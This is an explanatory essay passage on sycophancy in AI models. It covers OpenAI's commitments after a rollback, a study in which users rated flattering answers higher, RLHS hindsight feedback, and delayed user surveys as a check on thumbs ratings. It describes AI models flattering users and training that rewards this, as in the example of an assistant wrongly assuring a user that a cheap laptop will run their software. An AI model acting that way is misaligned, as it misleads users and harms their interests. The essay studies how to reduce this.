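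OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to its testers' impressions and let volunteers try some models early. These changes rely more on the considered judgment of a few people, which is risky because OpenAI's staff may not share its users' tastes. This difference in taste matters less when judging whether a model encourages people to act on impulse than when judging how long an answer should be.

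### Immediate ratings and later judgments

People's liking for flattering answers extends beyond one faulty update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both in a study with hypothetical conversations and in one where people talked to the AI themselves. The difference is modest, but training on such ratings rewards sycophancy every time it appears, so the model can become much more sycophantic.

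After the rollback, OpenAI said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This makes sense if users tire of flattery after a few weeks, but less so if they grow dependent on an assistant that always agrees with them, as the title of the sycophancy study suggests, because they may then keep coming back and report that they are satisfied. Continued use is particularly hard to interpret, for the same reason that the length of a visit is hard to interpret in the model of the two selves.

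Long-term satisfaction is also hard to measure. Platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that most changes to a feed had too small an effect on overall satisfaction for them to detect. Even the major ranking overhaul that Facebook tested in 2018 raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. One platform suggested asking about a single session instead, which is broader than asking about one post but more likely to register a change than asking about overall satisfaction.

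The equivalent for an assistant is to ask users about a particular answer after they have had time to use it. *RLHS* (2025) tests a version of this in which raters give feedback only after a simulation of what happens next. For example, someone might be delighted when an assistant tells them that a cheap laptop can run their video-editing software, but much less so after finding out that it can't. Models trained on immediate feedback earned higher immediate ratings, but those trained on hindsight feedback earned higher ratings once the outcome was known, served users' actual interests better and caused less regret.

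This is good evidence that the timing of a question can change which model wins, but weaker evidence that the method would work for ChatGPT, because a simulation can only include consequences that its designers can predict. They can easily simulate whether a laptop runs a program, but not whether someone should have quit their job to sell candles. A simulation that overestimated the business's chances would reward the wrong advice.

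A developer could instead pick a random sample of conversations in which real users asked for advice, wait two weeks and ask them whether the advice had helped. It could then predict these answers for every response and add the predictions to the immediate ratings as another reward, much as platforms do with "worth your time" surveys. But platforms predict survey answers poorly, so it would be safer to start by using the answers to check the thumbs ratings. If the advice users liked at once is usually the advice they are glad of two weeks later, the weight given to thumbs ratings is justified. If the two differ for personal advice but not for cooking or code, the developer could lower the weight on thumbs ratings for personal advice alone.

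Delayed surveys have their own errors. Many people won't reply, and those who do may have forgotten what the assistant told them. They may also judge the advice by how things turned out. Someone who followed sound advice not to put all their savings into one company may resent it if the share price doubles. For decisions like that, the survey could show people the assistant's original answer and ask whether its reasons were good, without mentioning the outcome.
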